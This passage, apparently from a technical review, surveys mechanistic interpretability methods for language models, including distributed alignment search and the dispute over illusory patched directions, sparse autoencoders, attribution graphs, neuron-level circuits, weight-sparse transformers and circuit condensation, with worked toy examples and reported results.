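Méloux and colleagues point out that a researcher may only want to predict or control the model's behaviour, and several explanations can serve that purpose equally well. But uniqueness matters when someone claims that the model reached its answer in one particular way.

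In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose a way to test whether two models use the same algorithm without first working out what it is. They make variants of each model by altering components outside its circuit, then check whether each variant's internal representations are closer to those of its own model or the other model. If the two models share an algorithm, variants should be closer to their own model only about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If variants are always closer to their own model, the score is 0.

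They calibrated the score on transformers built to carry out six known algorithms for the same task, and the score distinguished the algorithms well. On IOI, pairs of models within the GPT-2 and Pythia families scored 0.73 and 0.92 on average, while pairs from different families scored 0.13. This matches earlier findings that the two families use different circuits.

In principle, the same score could compare two circuits from one model by treating each as a separate model. But to make the variants, Sun and Toneva assume that altering components outside the circuit leaves the algorithm unchanged. This assumption may fail if a model has several circuits for the same task, because the components outside one may belong to another. The result could then depend on which circuit the researcher found first.

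## Patching directions in distributed representations

The searches described so far choose among whole components. If a network spreads its features over many neurons, there may be no set of neurons that gives a clean explanation, however good the search is.

Suppose two neurons store two features, F and G, as

neuron 1 = F + G, neuron 2 = F − G.

Later layers recover F as half the sum of the two activations and G as half their difference. On the base input, which receives the patch, F and G are both 1. On the source input, which supplies the new values, F is 3 and G is 5. A researcher wants to raise F to 3 and leave G alone:

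| Patch | Neurons | F | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron 1 | (8, 0) | 4 | 4 |
| Neuron 2 | (2, −2) | 0 | 2 |
| Both neurons | (8, −2) | 3 | 5 |
| Along the direction (1, 1) | (4, 2) | 3 | 1 |

Patching neuron 1 changes both features, and patching neuron 2 moves F in the wrong direction. Patching both gives F the correct value but also changes G, so no set of neurons isolates either feature. The patch in the last row adds 2 to each neuron, which raises F and leaves the difference between the neurons unchanged.

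This works perfectly because the two features lie along perpendicular directions. In superposition, the directions can't all be perpendicular. In the earlier example of five arrows in a plane, moving the state along one arrow also changes the readings along the other four. Two of those readings change by 81% as much, in the opposite direction.

### Learning which direction to patch

The last row of the table is an example of subspace patching. If h_b and h_s are the activation vectors on the base and source inputs, and v is a direction of length 1, the patched vector is

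h_b + (v · h_s − v · h_b) v.

The bracketed term is the difference between the two inputs along v. In the example, v is (1, 1)/√2 and the source minus the base is (6, −2), so the patch adds (2, 2).

Usually nobody knows the right direction in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns it by training:

1. Write a simple algorithm for the task. For IOI, it might record whether the repeated name came first or second, then output the other name.
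2. For a pair of inputs, run the algorithm on the base input, but overwrite one variable with its value on the source input. Note the resulting answer, c.
3. Do the same to the network. Rotate its activation vector with a matrix W, overwrite the first k coordinates with those of the source, and rotate back.
4. Adjust W by gradient descent so that the patched network becomes more likely to answer c. The network's own weights stay fixed.

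In the notation of Grant and colleagues, slightly simplified, the patched vector is

ĥ = W⁻¹ [(I − D) W h_b + D W h_s],

where I is the identity matrix and D keeps the first k coordinates and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises

L(W) = −(1/N) Σ log p(c | x, ĥ),

summed over N pairs, where p is the probability that the patched network gives to c on the base input x. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new pairs on which the patched network answers c.

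DAS is based on causal abstraction, under which an algorithm describes a network if matching interventions on the two have matching effects. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement doesn't by itself establish where the network represents each variable.

DAS can find structure that patching whole components misses. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, cite a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, equal or unequal. The network implements the obvious algorithm exactly, but only in distributed representations. In GPT-2 small, they trained a single direction to carry the position of the repeated name in IOI. The direction reached 70% accuracy in the residual stream after layer 8. Directions trained on single attention heads in that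 layer reached 0%, and the two most important heads together reached less than 20%. Wang and colleagues had identified the same two heads, so the two methods give the same result about which heads matter most. But accuracy counts only changed answers, so a head that scores 0% may still contribute.

The size of a single-direction explanation can't be compared with a count of neurons or heads. Although a direction is one-dimensional, in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small it can have 3,072 non-zero entries, one per neuron. There are also far more options to search, because directions form a continuous range rather than a finite list of components.

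### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the effect of this freedom with a toy network that has one input x and three hidden units, h1 = x, h2 = 0 and h3 = x. The output is 0 · h1 + 2 · h2 + 1 · h3, which equals x. The signal travels through h3. The unit h1 is causally disconnected because its output weight is 0. Changing h2 would change the output, but h2 is dormant, meaning that no input activates it.

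With base x = 1 and source x = 5, the possible patches give:

| Patch | Hidden units | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | +4 |
| h1 and h2, both whole | (5, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Along h1 + h2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | +4 |
| Along h1 − h2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 | −4 |
| All three units | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | +4 |

Patching along h1 + h2 changes the output to exactly what the source input would give, but this apparent success depends on changing h2, which no input changes. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from h1, which the output ignores, and writes half of it into h2. Patching h1 and h2 whole has no effect, because the change along h1 − h2 moves the output by −4 and cancels the effect of the change along h1 + h2.

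Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. On IOI, the heads that steer attention send the position of the repeated name through the residual stream to the heads that copy the right name. The MLP block in layer 8 lies between them and, according to Wang and colleagues, contributes little. Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction on this block's neurons and another on the residual stream just after it, both at the last token. They tested them on new names, objects and sentence templates:

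| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

A fall of 100% brings the logit difference to zero, and a negative fall means that the model became more confident in the right name. Patching the direction in the MLP layer removes nearly half of the difference, but patching the whole layer, which includes that direction, slightly strengthens the right answer. Removing the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero also eliminates most of the direction's effect. The direction in the residual stream keeps most of its effect without its disconnected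 part, which Makelov and colleagues took to be the part that the three main copying heads don't use to determine where they attend.

Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that the MLP layer really carries the name's position in two directions whose effects cancel, although the IOI circuit has cancellation on a larger scale, between heads that copy the name and heads that suppress it. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones, so the existence of such a direction doesn't depend on what the layer has learned. They also argue that nearly every MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream should contain such a direction, and it would be surprising if all those layers took part in the task.

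### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu and colleagues, who include developers of DAS, reject the word "illusion" and regard such directions as facts about the geometry of the network's representations. Part of their argument is that the test that removes a direction's disconnected part can reject the right direction. In the toy network, h3 plainly carries the signal, but removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). They calculate that patching with this shorter vector gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5.

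That calculation depends on not rescaling the remaining part to length 1. Makelov and colleagues do rescale it, because they patch along the line it spans, and the output is then 5. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would strengthen their objection, but their formula no longer gives the difference between the two patches once the parts are rescaled. The rescaled test doesn't support Makelov and colleagues here either, because it also gives 5 for h1 + h2. The toy network's output depends on only one direction, so every direction that affects the output leaves the same remaining part once rescaled.

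A better argument for Wu and colleagues is that the toy network has no privileged axes. The directions h1 + h2, h1 − h2 + 2h3 and −h1 + h2 + h3 are perpendicular to one another. With these as axes, the network carries its signal through h1 + h2, so the "illusory" direction is now the faithful one. The output does not depend on the second direction, and no input activates the third. Makelov and colleagues raise this argument themselves and answer that in GPT-2 a similar change of axes would have to mix activations from an MLP layer with those from the residual stream. They say that heads and MLP layers do different enough work for the boundary between components to matter.

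The two sides also disagree about what the IOI figures measure. Wu and colleagues take 4.2% accuracy as a failure to find any structure, since they routinely get much higher scores with DAS (around 85% in one study of the model Alpaca). They add that a large percentage fall in the logit difference can be trivial. If a model gives one of two names a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers this to 0.5025, the difference has fallen by about 50% but the answer hasn't changed. Makelov and colleagues use the logit difference because several components often share one signal. If patching each of three components removes half of the difference, patching all three would change the answer. In IOI the model starts with a clear preference, so a 46.7% fall is substantial, but it isn't enough to control the answer.

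Makelov and colleagues also trained DAS to swap facts in GPT-2 XL, for example to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The learned directions worked, but they had no effect without the disconnected part. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on a single pair of facts. Such training only selects for a direction that returns the source's answer, and many directions could probably do that. This objection seems right, and it makes the factual experiment weaker evidence than the IOI one.

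### Why learned directions exceed the whole state

In the IOI table, patching the direction in the residual stream also changes the output more than patching the whole state. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) explains when this happens and shows that it's common. The paper uses whole-state patching as its reference, which copies the entire activation vector at a location and involves no learning.

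Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let w be the gradient of the output, taken halfway between them. To first order, which means ignoring how the gradient changes along the way, patching along a direction d of length 1 has the effect

e(d) = (w · d)(d · Δ),

and patching the whole state has the effect w · Δ. For any full set of perpendicular directions, the separate effects add up to that of the whole state. In the toy network, h1 + h2, h1 − h2 and h3 contribute 4 − 4 + 4 = 4. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the remaining parts push the output back.

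For one pair of inputs, the largest effect of any single direction is

½ (w · Δ + |w| |Δ|),

which it reaches midway between the directions of w and Δ. In the toy network, w is (0, 2, 1) and Δ is (4, 0, 4), so the maximum is about 8.3. Patching along that direction takes the output from 1 to 9.3, although the source input itself gives only 5.

The cross-entropy loss of ordinary DAS favours such directions because it keeps falling as the desired answer becomes more probable, even after the effect exceeds that of the source input. Tanyel and Ayvaz call such an objective effect-seeking. A squared-error loss with a particular effect as its target does not favour these directions, and neither does a method that ignores the output, such as taking the difference between the average states of two classes.

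Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 90 tasks in fourteen models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They started with the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect, T, as replacing the whole input. In 1,124 combinations of model and task, patching some direction could have an effect significantly larger than T. DAS with cross-entropy found such a direction in 1,096 of them, with a median effect between 1.64 and 3.00 times T, depending on the model. When they changed only the loss, to squared error with T as the target, the effect was typically within about 3% of T. The excess generally remained on new inputs, so ordinary overfitting is not the main cause.

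The angle between w and the average change in the state predicts how large the excess can get. For tasks with two possible answers, the median angle was 79.7 degrees, so most of the difference between two inputs lies in directions that barely affect the output. At that angle, the theory gives a maximum of about 3.3 times T.

Tanyel and Ayvaz compared the methods at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in the six smallest models. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of them. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judges a movie from the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it". Patching the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 moves the judgment by about 0.09 T, but patching the DAS direction moves it by 0.86 T. When Tanyel and Ayvaz froze the attention weights in later layers, the DAS effect also fell to 0.09 T. The learned direction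 works mainly by increasing later heads' attention to a word that would otherwise receive little. Across all locations, freezing attention removed 58% of the total excess of DAS over whole-state patching.

The result again depended on the target. Training with a squared error toward the local whole-state effect gave an effect close to it, but the same loss with T as the target overshot at most locations. The first-order theory is less accurate inside the network, where DAS exceeded the predicted maximum at 4,894 locations in at least one training run. The comparison doesn't depend on the theory, since it uses the measured effects of both patches.

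Ranking methods by effect size partly favors DAS, because DAS is trained to find the largest effect. On CausalGym, a benchmark that ranks methods this way, the published scores for DAS are typically two to three times those of whole-state patching. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that the benchmark's code swapped the base and source token positions, which mattered on 19 of its 29 tasks. After they corrected this, simple probes and differences of means came close to whole-state patching on those 19 tasks, while DAS still scored higher than whole-state patching on all of them.

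They recommend a check that needs at most five patched runs for each test pair:

1. Measure the effect of whole-state patching at the same location, either alone or as an addition to one other region of the same layer, whichever is larger.
2. Report the learned effect as a multiple of this one. If it is larger, attribute the excess to the training objective and don't count it as stronger evidence about the location.
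3. If whole-state patching has no significant positive effect, don't take the learned effect as evidence that the network uses the location.

They also advise repeating the learned patch with attention frozen.

The check measures the size of an effect, which doesn't establish whether the direction is the right one. In the toy network, patching h1 + h2 has exactly the same effect as patching the whole hidden state, so the direction passes if the location includes all three units and fails only if the location is h1 and h2 alone. The IOI direction in the residual stream has a larger effect than the whole state, so it fails the check, although Makelov and colleagues have good evidence that the model uses it.

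A component can also matter despite having zero effect when another component can substitute for it, as with the inputs of an OR. Adding a second region, as in step 1, detects simple cases, but Tanyel and Ayvaz acknowledge that it misses effects that require three or more regions together.

They don't regard the excess as a measurement error, because patching the direction does move the output further than patching the whole state. The network and the inputs determine whether any direction can have this larger effect, but the size of the excess for a learned direction depends largely on its training objective. Wu and colleagues would call well-supported cases "latent causal structure", and the check is compatible with that description.

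### Maps that can match any algorithm

DAS normally allows only rotations, and causal abstraction itself has no such restriction. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without one, a perfect match exists between any network and any algorithm for the task, under five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same state in any layer.
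- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Each state identifies its input, so a flexible enough map can extract any variable the algorithm uses. Since every output is reachable, the map can also send each patched combination to a state that produces the algorithm's answer, and so can perform all of the algorithm's computation itself.

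Such maps can also be learned in practice. Sutter and colleagues used small reversible networks as maps on IOI and got perfect accuracy from Pythia models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly as the model's own accuracy did.

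Some assumption about how networks encode information is therefore necessary. Researchers usually assume that the encoding is linear, and so allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) supports this by noting that no one had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do so. But Sutter and colleagues point to work that found some concepts encoded non-linearly in other networks. If a language model does the same, a linear search could miss the variable, while a more flexible search could seem to find a variable that the model doesn't encode.

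Another defence is to require the map to generalise. The proof only shows that a suitable map exists, and Sutter and colleagues describe such a map as an extreme form of overfitting. When they trained a map on one set of names and tested it on another, accuracy was low. This test is useful but incomplete, because the maps for random models also worked on new sentences that used names seen in training.

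Linearity doesn't remove the problem entirely. The toy illusion and the excess that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured each need only one direction. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can combine causally unrelated features to imitate the variable the researcher is looking for. More expressive maps increased the risk, and in one constructed task they let the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends trying more expressive maps on demanding tasks when simple ones fail, because the real variable may have a non-linear form.

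### Patched states that no input produces

No input gives the toy network the state (3, 2, 1), since h2 is always 0 and h1 always equals h3. Patching h3 alone also gives an impossible state, (1, 0, 5), but that patch identifies the right unit. The mismatch between h1 and h3 is harmless there because the output ignores h1. Grant and colleagues' distinction between harmless and harmful departures fits both patches.

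They construct a small example in which a patch works through a normal mechanism on some inputs and through a normally inactive unit on others. Three ReLU units read a state of four numbers, and the network chooses class A if any unit is active. One kind of class A input activates the first unit, and the other kind activates the second. The two kinds of class B input activate nothing, and the third unit is inactive on all four kinds. Adding the average difference between the classes to the state changes the network's answer from B to A for both kinds of B input, as the researcher expected. For one kind, the patch activates the first unit, as a real A input would, but for the other it activates only the third.

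The same patch can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues add a context signal and a class C to the network. A signal of 0.9 is too weak to produce C on any natural input, but it produces C when combined with the patched state. A researcher who tested the patch only without that signal would miss this effect.

As a partial remedy, they add a second term to the DAS loss that pulls each patched state towards the average of natural states that already have the intended variable values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this term brought the patched states closer to natural ones without reducing accuracy. In a small synthetic network, training on a version of this term alone cut the measured distance from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned alignment also transferred better to unseen classes.

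They caution that keeping a patched state closer to natural states doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways stay closed. The patch in the toy illusion opens one even though it changes the state by only half as much as the natural difference between the two inputs. Common distance measures also failed to detect Liu and Chen's planted pathways. Grant and colleagues still defend causal interventions. Whether a departure from natural states matters depends on the claim being made, and they think that large enough sets of test interventions can serve many practical projects, even if they don't fully explain the network.

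### Control of the output or normal use

A successful subspace patch shows that overwriting the state in this way can change the output, at least on inputs like those tested. This can be enough to steer or edit a model, but it doesn't show that the model normally produces its answer through the patched direction.

A method for editing facts in a language model can work well, but its success is poor evidence of where the model stored them. One such method, ROME, makes a model state a new fact by changing the output weights of one MLP layer. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that these edits succeed even in layers where the original fact doesn't seem to be stored. Makelov and colleagues suggest that the edit can activate a dormant pathway instead of altering a stored fact. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, they closely approximated ROME's edits by intervening on a single direction, and this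 intervention had almost no effect without its disconnected part.

A claim that the network normally uses a direction also needs evidence from the unpatched network, and there is such evidence for the IOI direction in the residual stream. Natural sentences separate clearly along this direction according to which name comes first, and the heads that steer attention write to it. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which the copying heads' attention is most sensitive is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Patching the whole state at that location also changes more than half of the answers, so the effect doesn't depend on having trained a direction.

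The direction in the MLP layer was trained the same way and passed the same held-out test, but patching the whole layer doesn't weaken the right answer at all. The evidence supports saying that GPT-2 small uses the name's position as encoded in the residual stream after layer 8. For the MLP layer, it supports saying only that a researcher can influence the answer there. Even for the residual stream, 140.7% is what a trained direction can achieve, and the 123.6% from whole-state patching is a better estimate of what the model itself passes on at that point.

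## Changing the units or the network

Distributed alignment search looks for one direction that carries one variable, and the researcher has to name that variable in advance. Researchers have also tried to remove the entanglement, either by replacing neurons with units that each stand for one concept or by changing the weights so that small circuits exist. Both approaches can make explanations much smaller, but the explanations may describe a replacement for the model rather than the original model.

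### Splitting activations into features

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an internal code. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) typically has a code with many more entries than the input, and its training penalises it for having many of them active at once. For an activation vector x, the code is

f = g(W(x − b) + c),

where W, b and c are learned and g is a function such as ReLU. Each entry fᵢ is the strength of one feature, and each feature has its own direction dᵢ in activation space. The original vector is then

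x = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ + error,

where the error is whatever the features fail to reproduce.

In the earlier two-neuron example, feature F lies along (1, 1) and feature G along (1, −1), so F = 3 and G = 5 give the activations (8, −2). Suppose an SAE has learned both directions but estimates G as 4.5. Its reconstruction is (7.5, −1.5), with an error of (0.5, −0.5). If a researcher lowers F to 1 and adds the error back, the activations become (6, −4), the correct values for F = 1 and G = 5. Without the error, they become (5.5, −3.5), and G drops to 4.5 as a side effect.

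Changing one feature is therefore a form of subspace patching. The SAE's training doesn't use the model's answer, so it shouldn't favour directions with inflated effects, although choosing features by their effects afterwards reintroduces some of that bias. The training doesn't reward readable features either, as Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. People or language models label each feature later by looking at the inputs that activate it most, and a label can predict those inputs well without describing what the feature does.

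The errors can be large. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually made a model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This damage looks small in the usual percentage scores. If a model's loss is 2 normally, 12 with the layer zeroed and 2.5 with the SAE in its place, the SAE "recovers" 95% of the loss, even though a rise from 2 to 2.5 makes a language model much worse.

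### Feature circuits and attribution graphs

To build a feature circuit, a researcher attaches SAEs to several layers, scores every feature with a gradient method, keeps the highest-scoring ones and ablates the rest. The standard procedure also allows error terms as nodes in the circuit. This makes the circuit more faithful, but each error node contains unexplained activity, so the faithfulness score no longer measures how much of the behaviour the features account for. According to *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, the feature circuits Marks and colleagues built needed thousands of nodes and hundreds of thousands of edges.

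Features also enlarge the pool of candidates. The table compares three kinds of unit in Llama-3.1-8B, at the thousand runs a second assumed earlier, for SAEs eight times as wide as the residual stream:

| Units | Candidates | Time to test each one | Time to test each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 1,024 | 1 second | 9 minutes |
| MLP neurons | 458,752 | 8 minutes | 3.3 years |
| SAE features of the MLP outputs | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes | 17 years |

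Counting the same feature at each token position as a separate node multiplies the last column by about 100 for a ten-token prompt. Gradient scores avoid most of this computation, because one backward pass scores every candidate and a binary search through a ranked list of a million features takes only 20 tests. But a search over features then relies even more on scores for single units, which can miss backup units.

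A transcoder goes further than an SAE. It reads the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output through sparse features, so it replaces the block's computation. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature can also contribute to the outputs of later blocks. Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used one to build attribution graphs, which trace a single answer roughly as follows:

1. Run the prompt with the transcoder in place of the MLP blocks, and add error terms so that the activations match the original model's.
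2. Hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values on this prompt. Each feature's input is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier features.
3. Draw an edge for each contribution and remove the weak ones.
4. Change a feature in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

In the best-known example, described by Šekrst and Geld, Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph shows a "Texas" feature active as an intermediate step. When Lindsey and colleagues (2025) suppressed that feature and added one for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

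The graph describes the transcoder, which can match the original model's outputs while computing them differently. Matching outputs are therefore weak evidence that the two share a mechanism. The fourth step is better evidence, because the original model produces "Sacramento". Šekrst and Geld conclude that the intervention reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the features the researchers changed still belong to the transcoder.

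Because the graph holds attention fixed, it also can't show why a head attends where it does. In IOI, that would hide how the steering heads influence the copying heads. The graphs also take a lot of human effort per prompt. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which developed the graphs, has since shifted its priorities from decomposing models into components towards safety work likely to have an impact within about 18 months.

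### The return to neurons

Researchers adopted learned features because neurons seemed impossible to interpret. A 2023 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. On its interpretability rubric, the median neuron of a small one-layer model scored 0 out of 14.

In Qwen3-32B, by contrast, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and only 2–4% are not yet understood. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on the weakest activation counted and on what counts as one function. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent mixing to neurons expanding from one idea to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

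Tigges and colleagues tested how well neuron descriptions predict when neurons fire. Given a neuron's description, a judge model could distinguish with 95% accuracy between passages that make the neuron fire and random text. They also found that neurons have most of their influence at extreme activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%. They acknowledge that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

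A neuron can also look incoherent because researchers examine only what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream. In Part 1, they interpreted that vector with the Jacobian lens, which uses gradients averaged over many token positions to translate internal states into words. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking tool and a Gospel writer, and adds "John" in both cases. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. The many neurons behind a single fact tend to represent related concepts.

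Circuits made of neurons need no replacement model and leave no reconstruction error. Arora and colleagues compared neurons with SAE features in Llama-3.1-8B on subject–verb agreement. Earlier comparisons had mostly used the outputs of MLP blocks, where each neuron's contribution is already mixed with the others'. Measuring neurons before that mixing made circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues then replaced integrated gradients with RelP, a scoring method that treats the network as linear around the current prompt when it computes gradients. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, about as few units as with SAE features. Since they ran the final tests on the original model, the linear approximation affects only which neurons they chose.

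They also repeated the Dallas question with neurons. An automatic search found 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. The 23 neurons were chosen from a larger circuit because their descriptions were readable, and nobody showed that they are minimal. There are also far more connections than neurons. In the agreement task, keeping just over 80% faithfulness took about 100,000 connections among 1,000 preselected neurons.

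Critics mostly dispute how widely the results apply. inneratom-ai points out that the sparsity figures of Tigges and colleagues come from one mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few specialised blocks. In two other such models, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens, though inneratom-ai has not run this check on the model Tigges and colleagues used. The largest Gemma 3 model also needs about 286,000 neurons per token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged, so a full account of a prediction would be very long even if each neuron had one clear function.

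Even if MLP neurons are clean, the rest of the network may not be. Linsefors (2026) argues in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* that compression happens mainly in the residual stream, where it is needed more. If so, a researcher can intervene on single neurons in the MLP blocks but may still need learned directions for the residual stream that connects them. Neuron circuits describe the original model, but they have the same problems described earlier for other circuits, with backups, replacement values and multiple minimal sets.

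### Training weight-sparse networks

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), OpenAI researchers tried to prevent entanglement during training. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about 1 in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

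For each of 20 tasks with two possible answers, the researchers trained a mask to mean-ablate as many nodes as possible while keeping the loss at 0.15, which means a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. Here an edge is a single non-zero weight, a much finer unit than the edges between heads in earlier sections. The sparse models had circuits about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with similar pretraining loss. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the full model severely damaged performance on that circuit's task.

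One circuit closes a quotation with the right mark using 12 nodes and 9 edges. Another determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. The researchers therefore predicted that a long list would dilute the signal, and the full model did fail on long nested lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. A successful prediction about new inputs to an unpruned model is stronger evidence than a faithfulness score, because it doesn't depend on replacement values.

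The masks still left some unnecessary nodes, which the researchers removed by hand, so the search alone doesn't guarantee any of the four grades of minimality. Sparsity also doesn't always remove backup routes. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports circuits for 16 story prompts in a sparse testbed model. With 20 neurons, 14 of the 16 circuits kept at least 95% of the probability of the right word. But for some prompts, removing a circuit that could produce the word left much of the word's probability intact, which suggests that other routes also supported it.

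Training the sparse OpenAI models also took 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as training dense models of similar ability. Making a model of a given size sparser simplifies its circuits but worsens its predictions, while a larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has simpler circuits and predicts better. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) reports that keeping such models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero parameters remains difficult.

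These circuits explain the sparse models, not the dense models that people use. To connect the two, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. They changed a quotation-mark signal in the sparse model from double to single and translated the change into the dense model, whose probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar test on colons and line breaks had a weaker effect. As with the "Sacramento" test, the original model's response supports the explanation, but these are only two preliminary cases.

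*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) constrains a smaller part of the network. In its model, Steerling-8B, a concept module between the transformer and the output layer splits each logit exactly into contributions from concepts and a remainder. The model's average benchmark score is within about 10% of the scores of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. But the split covers only the last step, so it doesn't identify the heads and neurons that produced the concepts.

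### Condensing a circuit after training

*Circuit Condensation*, from August 2026, changes an existing model instead of training a new one. It leaves the original weights frozen and trains a low-rank adapter, a small set of additional weights. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges with a version of EAP-IG.
2. Cut the weakest 30% by feeding corrupted values through them.
3. Train the adapter to bring the pruned model's output distribution close to the original's.
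4. Keep the cut if accuracy and performance on general text stay within 5 percentage points and 5% of the original levels on held-out data. Otherwise undo it and try a smaller cut.

Across four tasks and eight models, the condensed circuits were smaller than those from EAP-IG on the unchanged model in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same search without the adapter gave larger circuits in 29 cases, so the gain comes mainly from changing the weights. The reduction in size varied by task, from about 18-fold for IOI and for repeating a sequence to 2.7-fold for Docstring. The procedure also raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by a median of 9% on text it had not used.

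Nineteen circuits were small enough to test every subset. In 11 of them no smaller subset passed, so those 11 are subset-minimal. They may not be cardinally minimal, because a smaller circuit could use edges that the search had already discarded. In the worst of the other eight, the procedure kept 12 edges when three were enough.

The study also removed edges in pairs, 169,476 times in 48 runs, and found at least one interacting pair in every circuit. This is not very surprising, because two edges on the only path to an answer interact like the inputs of an AND gate. Small circuits made of such paths will nearly always contain interactions, so condensing a circuit doesn't make its parts independent. It does make the interactions easier to check, because the matched circuits from the unchanged models would have needed a median of 55 times as many pair tests.

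There is some evidence that the condensed circuits reflect the original model. Their edges already ranked high in the original, and a median of 96.5% of their answers matched its answers. But the adapter was trained to match the original's outputs, so matching answers are not enough to show that the mechanism is the same. In GPT-2 small on IOI, the condensed circuit has 24 heads, 17 of which Wang and colleagues had identified. It keeps all three primary copying heads but drops three of the eight backups, so it is at best a sufficient part of the original mechanism.

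A further IOI test suggests that the adapter makes the model follow the algorithm proposed by Wang and colleagues more closely. The study overwrote the variable that the algorithm assigns to the steering heads and checked whether the answer changed as predicted. It did so in 93% of cases in the condensed circuit but in only 64.5% in the unmodified model. The condensed circuit therefore explains the adapted model but is only a hypothesis about the original. Running the original weights through the same few edges would test that hypothesis directly. However, the search without the adapter rarely found circuits that small, which suggests that the original weights would often fail.
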